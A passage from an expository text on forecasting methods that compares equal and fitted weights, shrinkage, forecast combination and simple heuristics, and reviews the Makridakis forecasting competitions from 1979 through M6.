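Wainer then assumes that the right weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and that the forecaster uses 0.5 for every cue. For uncorrelated cues, he mistakenly puts the expected loss at 1/96 of the variance per cue. The average squared error in the weights is 1/48, so the loss is twice his figure, or about 2 percentage points per cue, which is still small for two or three cues.

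### When a true cue makes the forecast worse

Equal weights lose little accuracy because of the flat maximum, meaning that accuracy falls only slightly as weights move away from the best ones. Equal weights can beat fitted weights only if the fitted weights also contain errors, as weights estimated from limited data always do.

Suppose an outcome equals b times a standardized cue, plus random noise with a variance of s². A forecaster who drops the cue is using a weight of 0 where b is correct, which adds b² to the average squared error. A forecaster who fits the weight to n past cases gets an estimate that misses b by a random amount, and the average square of that miss is about s²/n. Dropping the cue therefore gives the better forecast whenever b² is smaller than s²/n, or equivalently when

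n < s² / b²

With b = 0.1 and s = 1, the cutoff is about 100 cases. With only 50 cases, dropping the cue adds 0.01 to the squared error, while estimating its weight adds about 0.02.

The cue in this example does affect the outcome, so the forecaster who includes it has the right theory. He still forecasts worse than someone who ignores it, because he has too little data to estimate the size of its effect well. Statisticians use "bias" for the error that comes from a deliberately wrong weight, and "estimation error" or "variance" for the error that comes from a noisy one.

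The argument for equal weights is the same, except that the wrong weight is a common value instead of zero. Suppose ten uncorrelated cues together explain 42.5 percent of an outcome's variance, five with a true weight of 0.15 and five with 0.25. Giving them all 0.20 misses each weight by 0.05, which adds 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025 to the expected squared error. Fitting ten separate weights means estimating nine more numbers than fitting one common weight, and each adds about 0.575/n, where n is the number of cases. The two additions are equal at a little over 200 cases, or about 20 per cue.

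That is close to Dawes's rule of thumb, but the answer depends on the spread of the weights. If the true weights were 0.05 and 0.35, fitted weights would need fewer than 30 cases to beat equal weights. The number of cases per cue is a useful warning sign, but choosing between the two methods also requires some idea of how unequal the cues are.

### Shrinkage

A forecaster can fit a cue's weight and then pull it part of the way toward zero. This method, called shrinkage, is a compromise between dropping the cue and using its full fitted weight.

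If he multiplies the estimate by a factor c, the estimation error falls to c² × s²/n, while the bias rises to (1 − c)² × b². The total is smallest when

c = b² / (b² + s²/n)

In the earlier example with 100 cases, this factor is one half. Dropping the cue or using the full estimate adds 0.01 to the error, while using half the estimate adds 0.005.

In practice b is unknown, so the forecaster usually tries several amounts of shrinkage and checks them on held-back data. Ridge regression is the standard way to shrink the weights of many cues at once. It picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. For uncorrelated standardized cues, it multiplies each regression weight by n/(n + λ), so with 100 cases and a λ of 100 it halves every weight.

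Ridge regression pulls weights toward zero, while equal weighting amounts to pulling them all the way to a common value. Zero is the better target when the forecaster believes, before seeing the data, that most cues on a long list are useless. If an expert has already picked a short list, a common value makes more sense.

### Where fitted weights win

A large sample is the most obvious condition that favors fitting, as in the psychiatric example. In the formula above, estimation error shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the error from using the wrong common weight stays the same. Wainer argues that large samples don't change the advice, because equal weights lose little even against the true weights. This is reasonable if 2 percentage points of variance don't matter, but the loss was much larger in the psychiatric data.

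Fitted weights also work better when some cues are much more useful than others. If only one of four uncorrelated cues matters and a forecaster adds up all four, the sum correlates 0.5 with the useful cue and so has half its validity. Predicting bankruptcy may be a case like this. In the study of 43 loan officers, they classified 74 percent of the firms correctly on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent correctly, so a forecaster would have little reason to give four other ratios the same weight.

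Giving a cue's weight the wrong sign is worse than getting its size wrong. With four equally useful, uncorrelated cues, reversing one by mistake gives a sum that correlates 0.5 with the correct one, compared with 0.87 for a sum that omits that cue. Wainer therefore advises discarding any cue whose direction is unclear. He also suggests running a regression to find the small and negative weights, which is a sensible check with a large sample. With a small sample, some of the signs will be wrong by chance, so the regression brings estimation error back in.

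The flat maximum disappears when cues are strongly negatively correlated. McClelland points out that such correlations are normal among options people seriously consider. Nobody considers a car that is both worse and more expensive than another. Among the eight cars that remained in one dataset after excluding such cars, quality and low cost correlated −0.87. With a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights capture only about 12 percent of the variance in the correct scores.

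McClelland's objection applies to one of Dawes's own examples, the choice of a police bullet in Denver in 1974. The police wanted bullets that stopped a person more reliably, and opponents feared worse injuries. Policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders, so the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman suggested equal weights. Ballistics experts rated the bullets, and the city council accepted the result. But stopping power and safety from injury had a correlation of −0.98, so a modest change in the weights could easily have led to a different bullet. Equal weights were a fair compromise between the two sides, but there was no outcome to predict and therefore no correct set of weights for them to approximate.

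### What the expert still supplies

Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Dawes thinks people are good at choosing variables and coding them so that a higher value on each predicts a higher outcome, but bad at combining them, which a computer can do.

Dawes cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors coded several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. These ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression using only the features the doctors had coded did predict survival. Dawes gives no result for new patients, so overfitting may account for some of the regression's success.

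His formula for marital happiness, lovemaking minus fighting, requires even less expertise. In a study of 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy couples fought more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In a second group of 27 people, the difference correlated 0.40 with ratings of happiness, although neither variable alone had a statistically significant correlation. Both samples are small, but the formula has no weights that could have been fitted to them.

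Equal weights can also be used when there is no outcome to fit. An admissions office may want to choose students who will have good careers, but it would have to wait twenty years to run the regression. It can still add up test scores, grades and ratings of recommendation letters, but it has to trust that it chose cues that predict good careers.

### Averages of forecasts

Forecasts from different people or models can also be treated as cues. They suit equal weights unusually well because they share a unit, each should clearly get a positive weight, and they usually correlate positively with one another.

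In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower average squared error than either set. They used each forecast's past errors to set its weight. Later researchers kept finding that a plain average did at least as well as weights fitted this way, a result that became known as the forecast combination puzzle.

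The basic formula shows why combining helps. Let two unbiased forecasts have error variances σ₁² and σ₂², let their errors correlate ρ, and give the first a weight of w. The combined error variance is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.44, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The optimal combination gives the better forecast a weight of 0.68 and has an error variance of 0.87. A plain average has an error variance of 0.91, only 0.04 higher. Both combinations beat the better forecast alone.

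*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows how estimating the weight affects the variance of the combined forecast. In the simplest case, where errors in the weight are independent of the forecasts, the variance rises by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. In the example, this increase is about 0.87/n after n past forecasts, so it takes more than 20 past forecasts for the fitted weight just to match the plain average. Economists who forecast once a year may need decades to collect that many, for a weight that improves little on the average. After only five forecasts, the fitted combination is worse than the better forecast on its own.

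A high correlation between forecasts makes the problem worse. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.9, the optimal weights would be 1.29 on the better forecast and −0.29 on the other. A negative weight can be correct in theory, but calculating it requires knowing the correlation precisely.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, also attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. They recommend ignoring the correlations and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its average squared error. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, this puts a weight of 0.59 on the better forecast and gives a variance of 0.88, which achieves most of the possible gain. They also reexamined a well-known case of the puzzle and found that the plain average's advantage was too small to matter in practice.

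*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation. The models behind the forecasts also have estimated parameters, and the noise from those estimates can hide even large differences caused by the weights, making it hard to distinguish two combinations with a standard test. This could explain why the puzzle persists in long records, where estimating a few weights should add almost no error. A study that finds no significant gain from fitted weights may therefore have been unable to detect one.

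Shrinkage also helps here. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) describes a 2019 proposal by Francis Diebold and Minchul Shin to pull fitted weights toward a plain average instead of toward zero. The forecaster can stay close to the average when the record is short and give better forecasts more weight when it is long. He still has to choose how strongly to pull, but that is one number instead of the nine separate weights that ten forecasts would otherwise require.

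## Decision rules that use only one or a few cues

An equal-weight sum uses every cue, but some rules ignore most cues and may decide on just one. Psychologists call these rules fast-and-frugal heuristics because they need little time and information. The best-known test of them, in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), used the task of judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants.

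### Essen or Bremen?

One cue for a city's size is whether it has a soccer team in the top league. When only one of two cities has a team, that city is larger 87 percent of the time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this hit rate the cue's "ecological validity", though it is a share of right answers and not a correlation.

Their main rule, take-the-best, works like this:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, pick that one.
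2. Otherwise, look at the cue with the highest hit rate.
3. If one city has a "yes" on that cue and the other doesn't, pick the city with the "yes" and stop.
4. If the cue doesn't separate them, go to the cue with the next-highest hit rate. If you run out of cues, guess.

Tallying is the equal-weight version. It counts each city's "yes" answers, picks the city with more, and guesses if they tie.

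| Cue | Hit rate | Essen | Bremen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was once an exposition site | 91% | yes | no |
| Has a top-league soccer team | 87% | no | yes |
| Is on the Intercity train line | 78% | yes | yes |
| Is a state capital | 77% | no | yes |

Take-the-best picks Essen on the first cue and doesn't use the other three. Tallying picks Bremen because it has three positive cues and Essen has two. Essen is larger, with 627,000 people against Bremen's 551,000.

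A regression needs other cities to learn its weights from. Fitted to the remaining 18 of Germany's 20 largest cities, it gives this formula:

population = 415,000 + 289,000 (exposition site) − 80,000 (soccer team) + 666,000 (state capital)

All 18 cities are on the Intercity line, so they give no information about how that cue relates to population. The regression predicts 704,000 people for Essen and about a million for Bremen, so it also wrongly picks Bremen as the larger city. It gives a negative weight to having a soccer team in the top league, mostly because Berlin had 3.4 million people and no such team. Without Berlin, that weight rises to +281,000, but the regression still picks Bremen.

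This pair happens to make take-the-best look better than it is. Leipzig has the same answers as Essen on all four cues, so take-the-best also picks Leipzig over Bremen, which is wrong because Leipzig has only 511,000 people. Any fixed rule that uses only these four cues will get one of the two comparisons wrong.

### How the rules did

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the methods on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people, using nine cues. They simulated people who had heard of only some of the cities and knew only some of the facts about them. Averaged across all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8 percent of the time, regression 65.7 percent and tallying 65.6 percent. The scores are low because many of the simulated people knew very little and often had to guess. Take-the-best looked up about 6 pieces of information per pair, while the other methods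 used all 20.

The hit rates and the regression weights were calculated from the same 83 cities used to test the methods, so this was not an out-of-sample test. That should have helped regression, which had the most numbers to fit, so a tie is a good result for take-the-best. But the regression was fitted to population, so a very large city like Berlin could strongly affect the weights, while the test scored only which city was larger. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found late in their work that fitting the regression to the cities' ranks did slightly better.

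Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein followed this in 1999 with a proper test on 20 datasets, whose subjects ranged from house prices to the fertility of fish. Each method learned from half of the objects in a dataset and then compared pairs from the other half. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Data used for fitting | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 75 | 71 |
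| Equal weights | 73 | 69 |
| Regression | 77 | 68 |

Regression fitted the known cases best and predicted the new ones worst. Its accuracy fell nine points from the known cases to the new ones, while the simple rules lost four each. The methods differed little on new cases, though, and the researchers probably hurt regression by splitting every cue at its median. A house could only have "many" or "few" bedrooms. Take-the-best needs little more than that, but regression could have used the actual numbers.

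### When the ignored cues don't matter

Take-the-best gives the same answers as the best weighted sum when each cue's weight is larger than all the later weights put together, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. If Essen has the first and third cues and Bremen has the last three, Essen scores 10 and Bremen 7, because the later cues cannot outweigh the first one that separates the two cities. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 2, Bremen wins the weighted sum by 7 to 6, but take-the-best still picks Essen.

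The weights also don't matter if one option is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Hamburg has a "yes" on all four cues and Cologne has a "yes" on only the first three, so any positive weights favour Hamburg.

A weaker kind of dominance is enough if we know the order of the weights. Going down the table, Cologne's running count of "yes" answers is 1, 2, 3, 3, and Bremen's is 0, 1, 2, 3. Cologne's count is never lower, so any set of positive weights that decreases from one cue to the next favours Cologne. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, list these three conditions as cases where a heuristic has no more bias than the best linear model. For take-the-best, this holds only if it searches the cues in the order of their true weights. Ranking cues by hit rate can give a different order, because each hit rate is calculated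 for one cue on its own.

### When ignoring cues helps

Take-the-best estimates only the direction and rank of each cue, so it has less estimation error than regression when there are few observations.

Correlated cues add to regression's difficulties. If two standardized cues have a correlation of r, the variance of each fitted weight is roughly

s² / (n × (1 − r²))

where s² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of cases. At r = 0.9, the variance is about five times what it would be with uncorrelated cues. Suppose large houses nearly always have many bedrooms. The data then contain few houses that could show whether buyers pay for the space or for the bedrooms, and regression has to guess at the split. Take-the-best doesn't try to separate them. It uses whichever cue has the better record, and the other would usually have given the same answer anyway.

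Correlation between cues can't fully explain why take-the-best keeps up with regression, because it did so on the German cities data, where the correlations between cues averaged only 0.19, ignoring signs.

The advantage also disappears with enough data. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love reanalysed the house-price dataset, which has 22 houses and ten cues. Take-the-best was more accurate than regression after learning from 20 pairs of houses, but less accurate after 100.

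### Somebody has to put the cues in order

Take-the-best is quick only once you know the order in which to check the cues. The psychologists Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson objected in 2002 that much of the work goes into finding that order. In the 1996 contest, Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated each cue's hit rate from the populations of all 83 cities, and anyone who knew those populations wouldn't need cues.

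With little data, the order of the cues is partly luck. In 25 percent of pairs, exactly one city has been an exposition site, and in 30 percent, exactly one has a soccer team. Someone who learns from 20 random pairs will therefore see the exposition cue distinguish the cities about five times and the soccer cue about six times, which is far too few to tell a hit rate of 91 percent from one of 87 percent.

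However, take-the-best needs only a rough cue order to keep most of its accuracy, at least for cities. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also tested a rule that tries the cues in random order. It was right 64.7 percent of the time on average, about one percentage point below take-the-best. With complete knowledge, the gap was about four points.

A computer can also choose the order of the cues. Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite a rule by the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues that sorts heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions. It was more accurate than standard methods that used up to 19 variables. A doctor can apply the rule in seconds, but a machine-learning procedure built it by searching patient records for the most useful questions.

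### Heuristics as regression with extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues object more fundamentally to the idea that ignoring information improves predictions. They show that tallying and take-the-best are extreme versions of a regression that uses all the cues, and that a less extreme version usually predicts better.

The analysis starts from ridge regression, which shrinks fitted weights toward zero. This is equivalent to a Bayesian prior, a belief held before seeing the data, that each weight follows a bell curve centred on zero. A narrower curve is a stronger prior and shrinks the weights more.

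Now suppose we already know the direction of every cue, so that all the weights must be positive. The prior is then the right half of the bell curve. If the full curve has a standard deviation of η, the average of that half is

η × √(2/π), or about 0.80η

As η approaches zero, the data have less influence, and every weight ends up at about 0.80η. Because the weights are equal and only their relative sizes affect which city gets the higher total, the result is tallying, even though the weights are tiny. If η is very large, the prior has almost no effect, and the result is a regression whose weights must have the right signs.

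The derivation of take-the-best uses a different prior, which removes the adjustments that regression makes for correlations between cues. When this prior is as strong as possible, each cue gets the weight it would have on its own, which is 2v − 1 for a hit rate of v. The exposition-site cue gets 0.82 and the soccer-team cue gets 0.74. Adding up these weights would still favour Bremen over Essen. The prior doesn't explain why take-the-best stops after one cue, so Parpart and colleagues must also specify that the cue with the largest weight decides alone.

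They then tested the whole range of priors on the same 20 datasets, with 10, 20 or 115 pairs to learn from. When the methods had to learn the direction of each cue from 10 or 20 pairs, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 datasets and take-the-best beat it in 18. But when the researchers supplied the right directions, regression beat tallying even with the smallest samples. Much of tallying's advantage therefore seems to come from regression getting the directions wrong, as it did with the soccer teams above. With known directions, a prior of medium strength beat both tallying and regression in all 20 datasets.

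This is strong evidence against the claim that throwing information away is best in itself, but weaker evidence against using the heuristics. Parpart and colleagues tried 21 strengths of the prior and compared their scores on the test pairs. A forecaster, however, has to choose a strength beforehand, which tallying does not require, and with only ten past comparisons has little data to guide the choice. The best strength was similar for small and large samples, which makes choosing easier, but it could differ from one subject to another.

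### The last purchase and last week's flu

Some one-cue rules rely only on what happened most recently. To decide which past customers were still active, managers at an airline and a clothing company assumed that anyone who had bought something in the last nine months would buy again. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report a 2008 test of this rule against a statistical model fitted to customers' purchase histories. The rule misclassified 23 percent of the airline's customers, and the model misclassified 27 percent. For the clothing company, the error rates were 17 percent for the rule and 25 percent for the model. The two did equally well for an online CD shop.

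The influenza case is better known because the less accurate model was Google's. Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the percentage of visits to American doctors that were related to flu. Its engineers picked 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. The following year, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

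Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google raised the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated doctor visits for flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google made two more updates before shutting the service down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends' estimates with a naive forecast that this week's percentage will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the naive forecast was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. A regression on last week's figure, with two fitted numbers, did about as well as the naive forecast.

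They suggest several reasons. Google's model had learned that flu comes in winter, but swine flu spread in summer. People also search for flu when it is in the news, even if they feel fine. Repeating last week's number avoids both problems, and it can't fall far behind an outbreak because the number is updated every week.

Simplicity may not explain the rule's success. The economist Jennifer Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse simplicity with the ability to adapt. Their own results support her. They also tested an equally simple rule, repeating the figure from a year earlier, and its average error was 0.73 points, nearly twice Google's. A complicated model that adjusted quickly to recent errors might have done well too.

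The comparison also somewhat favored the naive forecast. The American health agency that publishes the flu figures later revises them, and the main results use the revised figures, which weren't available at the time. With the figures as first published, the average errors were 0.27 points for the naive forecast, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Google. The agency also publishes each week's figure on the Friday of the following week, so the naive forecast for a week isn't available until that week is almost over. Google updated its estimates every day. On a Monday, the latest official figure would have been two weeks old, and the study didn't test how well repeating that figure would have worked.

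## Extrapolating a time series: the Makridakis competitions

Repeating last week's flu figure beat Google's model, but a forecaster can usually do better by using more of a series' past than its last value. Part of any recent movement is usually noise, and some of the rest may be a trend. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his collaborators have run contests since the 1970s to find out how complex a method needs to be to separate trend from noise. In the early contests, a few lines of arithmetic beat models that took an expert an hour per series, but machine learning won the later ones.

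### Smoothing and damping

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level and moves it part of the way toward each new value:

new level = old level + α × (new value − old level)

Suppose a shop's level is 100, it sells 110 units this month, and the smoothing weight α is 0.3. The new level is 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 103, which is also the forecast for every later month. The latest value gets a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on. The method repeats the last value if α is 1 and behaves much like a long-run average if α is close to 0. Robert Brown developed it after the Second World War, when the Navy had only mechanical calculators, to predict demand for thousands of items in navy warehouses.

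Moving the forecast only part of the way toward the latest value helps when that value contains noise. Suppose the shop's underlying level takes a random step every month with a variance of 1, and one-off events such as bad weather add noise with a variance of 6. The best α then solves α²/(1 − α) = 1/6, which gives 1/3, and next month's forecast has an RMSE of 3.0. Repeating the last value gives 3.6, because noise affects both the month the forecaster copies and the month she is trying to predict.

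For a series with a trend, a second equation smooths the trend, and a damping factor φ makes it fade:

level = α × value + (1 − α) × (old level + φ × old trend)

trend = β × (level − old level) + (1 − β) × φ × old trend

forecast h steps ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend

If φ is 1, the trend never fades and the method is the same as Holt's. With a trend of 5 and a φ of 0.9, the damped forecast rises by 4.5, 4.05 and 3.6 over the next three steps, or 12.2 in total, while Holt's rises by 15. After twenty steps, the damped forecast has risen by about 40 and Holt's by 100.

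Damping limits the harm from a badly estimated trend, which otherwise adds to the forecast error at every step. If a few lucky months make a trend of 3 per month look like 5, Holt's forecast is 40 too high after twenty months, while the damped forecast is about 20 too low. Damping also helps because real trends tend to weaken. Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* concludes that a damped trend applied to every series is difficult to beat.

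The finer settings of exponential smoothing seem to matter less. Makridakis and Hibon (1991, *Exponential smoothing*) tried different starting values and ways of penalizing errors on 1,001 series and found no effect on forecast accuracy.

### Theta and ARIMA

The Theta method sounds more elaborate than smoothing. Its standard version fits a straight line L to the series y and builds a second series, 2y − L, which is twice as far from the line as the original. It smooths the second series, extends the line, and averages the two forecasts. The averaging cancels the doubling, and for a long series the result is

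forecast h steps ahead = smoothed level + (slope / 2) × (h + (1 − α)/α)

Smoothing lags behind a rising series, and the term (1 − α)/α makes up for half of that lag. The rest is simple smoothing plus a drift of half the fitted slope. As Hyndman explains in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, he and a colleague worked out in 2003 that the method was this simple, three years after it won a major contest.

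ARIMA stands for "autoregressive integrated moving average". An ARIMA model typically predicts the next change in a series from a weighted sum of recent changes and recent forecast errors, with weights fitted to the data. It can therefore learn that weak sales tend to follow a month of heavy ones because customers have stocked up. Simple smoothing is the special case in which

predicted change = −(1 − α) × last forecast error

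In the shop example, the last error was 10, so the formula predicts a fall of 7, from 110 to 103.

ARIMA can therefore reproduce anything simple smoothing does. If it still forecasts worse, the analyst must have chosen the wrong terms or estimated the weights badly, or the series must have changed.

### The reception in 1979

Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, compared forecasting methods on 111 time series. The ARIMA models came from the Box-Jenkins procedure, in which an analyst studies each series and picks the model's terms by hand. Simple smoothing was more accurate than the ARIMA models, and averages of several methods beat the individual methods (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020, *Forecasting in social settings*).

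Makridakis and Hibon presented these results to the Royal Statistical Society, and Hyndman quotes from the discussion that followed. Maurice Priestley argued that a method's performance depends on the model the series follows and on the analyst's ability to identify and fit it. Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that Box-Jenkins could do so badly if properly applied, and suggested that the two were "more at home with simple procedures". Makridakis and Hibon replied that the evidence contradicted Priestley's theory, and advised Chatfield to read some psychology on how biases affect prior beliefs.

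Priestley was right that nothing beats the correct model, but his own condition, that the model be fitted correctly, is hard to meet because estimates from only a few dozen observations contain too much error. Chatfield's complaint was rude but fair, since one person had run all the methods.

### M1 and M2

Makridakis answered the critics with a larger contest, now known as M1. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) count it as the first real forecasting competition, because in earlier studies the researchers had supplied all the methods themselves. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports that seven experts ran 24 methods on up to 1,001 series from companies, industries and national statistics. They forecast six years ahead for yearly data, eight quarters for quarterly data and eighteen months for monthly data. The Box-Jenkins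 method took more than an hour per series, so the expert running it covered only 111.

More complex methods again failed to be reliably more accurate, and averages of methods again did well. But the evidence was stronger against Box-Jenkins than against complex methods in general. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) collected reviews of the contest, including one by Everette Gardner, then an information systems officer in the US Navy. Gardner saw no important advantage for Box-Jenkins anywhere. However, a complicated Bayesian model was best at avoiding large errors, and a method by Rudolf Lewandowski that searched among several curved trends was best at long range. Gardner attributed its success mainly to the fact that its trends faded, while methods with straight trends tended to overshoot.

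M2 was a smaller contest that ran in real time and let forecasters use their own judgement. Smoothing beat ARIMA there too.

### M3

For M3, Makridakis and Hibon collected 3,003 series from business, economics, finance and demography, and published the results in 2000. They scored the forecasts by symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which measures each error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual value. A forecast of 90 for an actual value of 110 therefore has an error of 20 percent.

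*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) lists these results. The "Naive 2" forecast is the last observed value, adjusted for the season.

| Method | 1 step ahead | 6 steps | 18 steps | Average of 1–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.4 | 14.0 | 18.2 | 13.0 |
| Damped trend | 8.8 | 14.3 | 18.9 | 13.6 |
| Box-Jenkins | 9.2 | 14.8 | 19.3 | 14.0 |
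| Neural network | 9.0 | 15.5 | 19.6 | 14.1 |
| Simple smoothing | 9.5 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| Holt's method | 9.0 | 15.8 | 20.2 | 14.6 |
| Naive 2 | 10.5 | 15.9 | 20.7 | 15.5 |

Theta's average error was 16 percent lower than that of Naive 2 and 7 percent lower than that of Box-Jenkins. The table also shows why damping is useful. Holt's full trend is more accurate than simple smoothing one step ahead but less accurate at longer range, while the damped trend is more accurate than both at all the horizons shown.

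Not all the methods that did well in M3 were simple, though. Hyndman points out that ForecastPro, a commercial program that chooses between smoothing and ARIMA models for each series, also did extremely well.

M3 included only one neural network. A follow-up contest in 2006, using 111 of the monthly M3 series, attracted many more, but none beat Theta. In their 2018 study, Makridakis and colleagues tested ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series, and the traditional methods were more accurate at every horizon. They had started the project after reading an article that claimed to predict share prices with surprising accuracy. They never got the details needed to replicate it, though they wrote to both researchers and the journal's editor.

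The longest of these series had 126 observations, and each model usually had to learn from a single series. That is very little data for a neural network, so the results were a poor guide to how well neural networks could forecast with more.

### M4

M4 had 100,000 series, recorded at intervals from yearly to hourly. The University of Nicosia, which organized it, counted 248 entrants, 50 of whom submitted forecasts for every series. The main benchmark was the average of the forecasts from simple smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend.

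Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *The M4 Competition*, report that all six pure machine-learning entries lost to this benchmark, and five lost even to Naive 2. But the winner, Uber data scientist Slawek Smyl, also used machine learning. He combined exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from many series at once, and his sMAPE was almost 10 percent lower than the benchmark's.

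The runner-up was a weighted average of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method. A second machine-learning model set the weights. Fitted weights often fail to beat a plain average, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle, but the competition's 100,000 series provided enough data to learn which method suits which kind of series.

Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos later ran several methods on data from three of the contests. They report the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a method's average error by the average error of a naive one-step forecast on the past data. Most forecasts in the contests are for more than one step ahead, so even good methods score above 1.

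| Method | M1 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 runner-up | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Average of automatic smoothing and ARIMA | 1.32 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Automatic smoothing | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Theta | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Simple smoothing, adjusted for season | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
| Naive 2 | 1.52 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| Last value | 1.79 | 1.50 | 1.70 |

The runner-up has the lowest error in all three columns, but a plain average of two standard methods achieves more than four-fifths of the runner-up's improvement over Naive 2 in each. The average also takes much less time to compute. The software company SAS notes that the last-value forecast took 12 seconds for all 100,000 series, while the two best entries took 6 and 32 days.

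The complicated methods also produced more reliable prediction intervals, which error averages don't measure. A 95 percent prediction interval should contain the actual value 95 percent of the time. On the M1 and M3 data, the intervals from automatic smoothing and ARIMA contained it as little as 77 percent of the time, compared with an average of 94.5 percent for the runner-up. A shop deciding how much spare stock to keep may care more about reliable intervals than about a slightly better central forecast.

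### M5

In M5, held in 2020, teams used more than five years of daily sales data to forecast the next 28 days for 3,049 products at each of ten Walmart stores, a total of 30,490 series. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the design. Adding up sales by store, state and type of product brought the total to 42,840 series. Teams also had prices, holidays and the days on which customers could spend food-assistance benefits.

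Many products sell nothing on most days, so measuring forecasts by absolute error can favor ones that are too low. Suppose a product sells 5 units every fifth day and none on the others. A forecast of 0 has an average absolute error of 1, while a forecast of 1, which is the correct average, has an error of 1.6. A shop that followed the forecast with the lower error would never stock the product. The average squared error is lower for the forecast of 1, at 4, than for the forecast of 0, at 5. M5 therefore used squared errors, scaled by those of a naive forecast, and gave more weight to series with higher sales revenue.

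This is how many of the 5,507 teams beat the simple benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Teams that beat it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 2,666 | 48.4% |
| Same day in the last season | 1,972 | 35.8% |
| Best exponential smoothing benchmark | 415 | 7.5% |

A student won with LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program. All five prize winners beat the smoothing benchmark by more than 20 percent, a far larger margin than in the earlier contests.

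The low success rate of the other teams is less informative than it looks. More than half of the teams stopped submitting before the organizers released the last month of data, so many of the losing forecasts may have been abandoned. In addition, 257 of the teams that lost to the smoothing benchmark had made a submission that would have beaten it, but selected a different one for the final score.

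The winners' success is the more important result because it contradicts J. Scott Armstrong and Kesten Green's 2015 claim that complexity harms accuracy whatever the method. In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners* (2022), Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues asked forecasting experts why machine learning had won this time. The most common explanation among the 17 who replied was the dataset.

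That explanation is plausible because the Walmart series are closely related. A model trained on all of them together can use up to 58 million daily observations, compared with at most 126 observations for a model of one M3 series. If crisps sell well before the Super Bowl in nine stores, the model can predict the same for the tenth. With so much relevant data, estimation error, the main weakness of complex models in the earlier contests, matters much less.

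The winners also used information that the smoothing benchmark did not, such as prices and holidays. Some of the 20 percent may therefore come from knowing about upcoming price cuts rather than from a better way of extrapolating past sales.

### M6

M6 moved to financial markets in 2022 and ran live for a year. Teams regularly estimated the chances that each of 100 shares and funds would rank in the top fifth by return, the next fifth, and so on, and chose how to invest in them. The simple benchmarks gave every asset a 20 percent chance of landing in each fifth and divided the money equally. Most teams did worse than the benchmark at forecasting, and most did worse at investing.

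The pooling that worked for crisps is much less useful for share prices. Investors who notice a pattern in share prices trade on it until it disappears, while Walmart's customers keep buying crisps before the Super Bowl even if a model predicts that they will.

### Which series, which measure, which rivals

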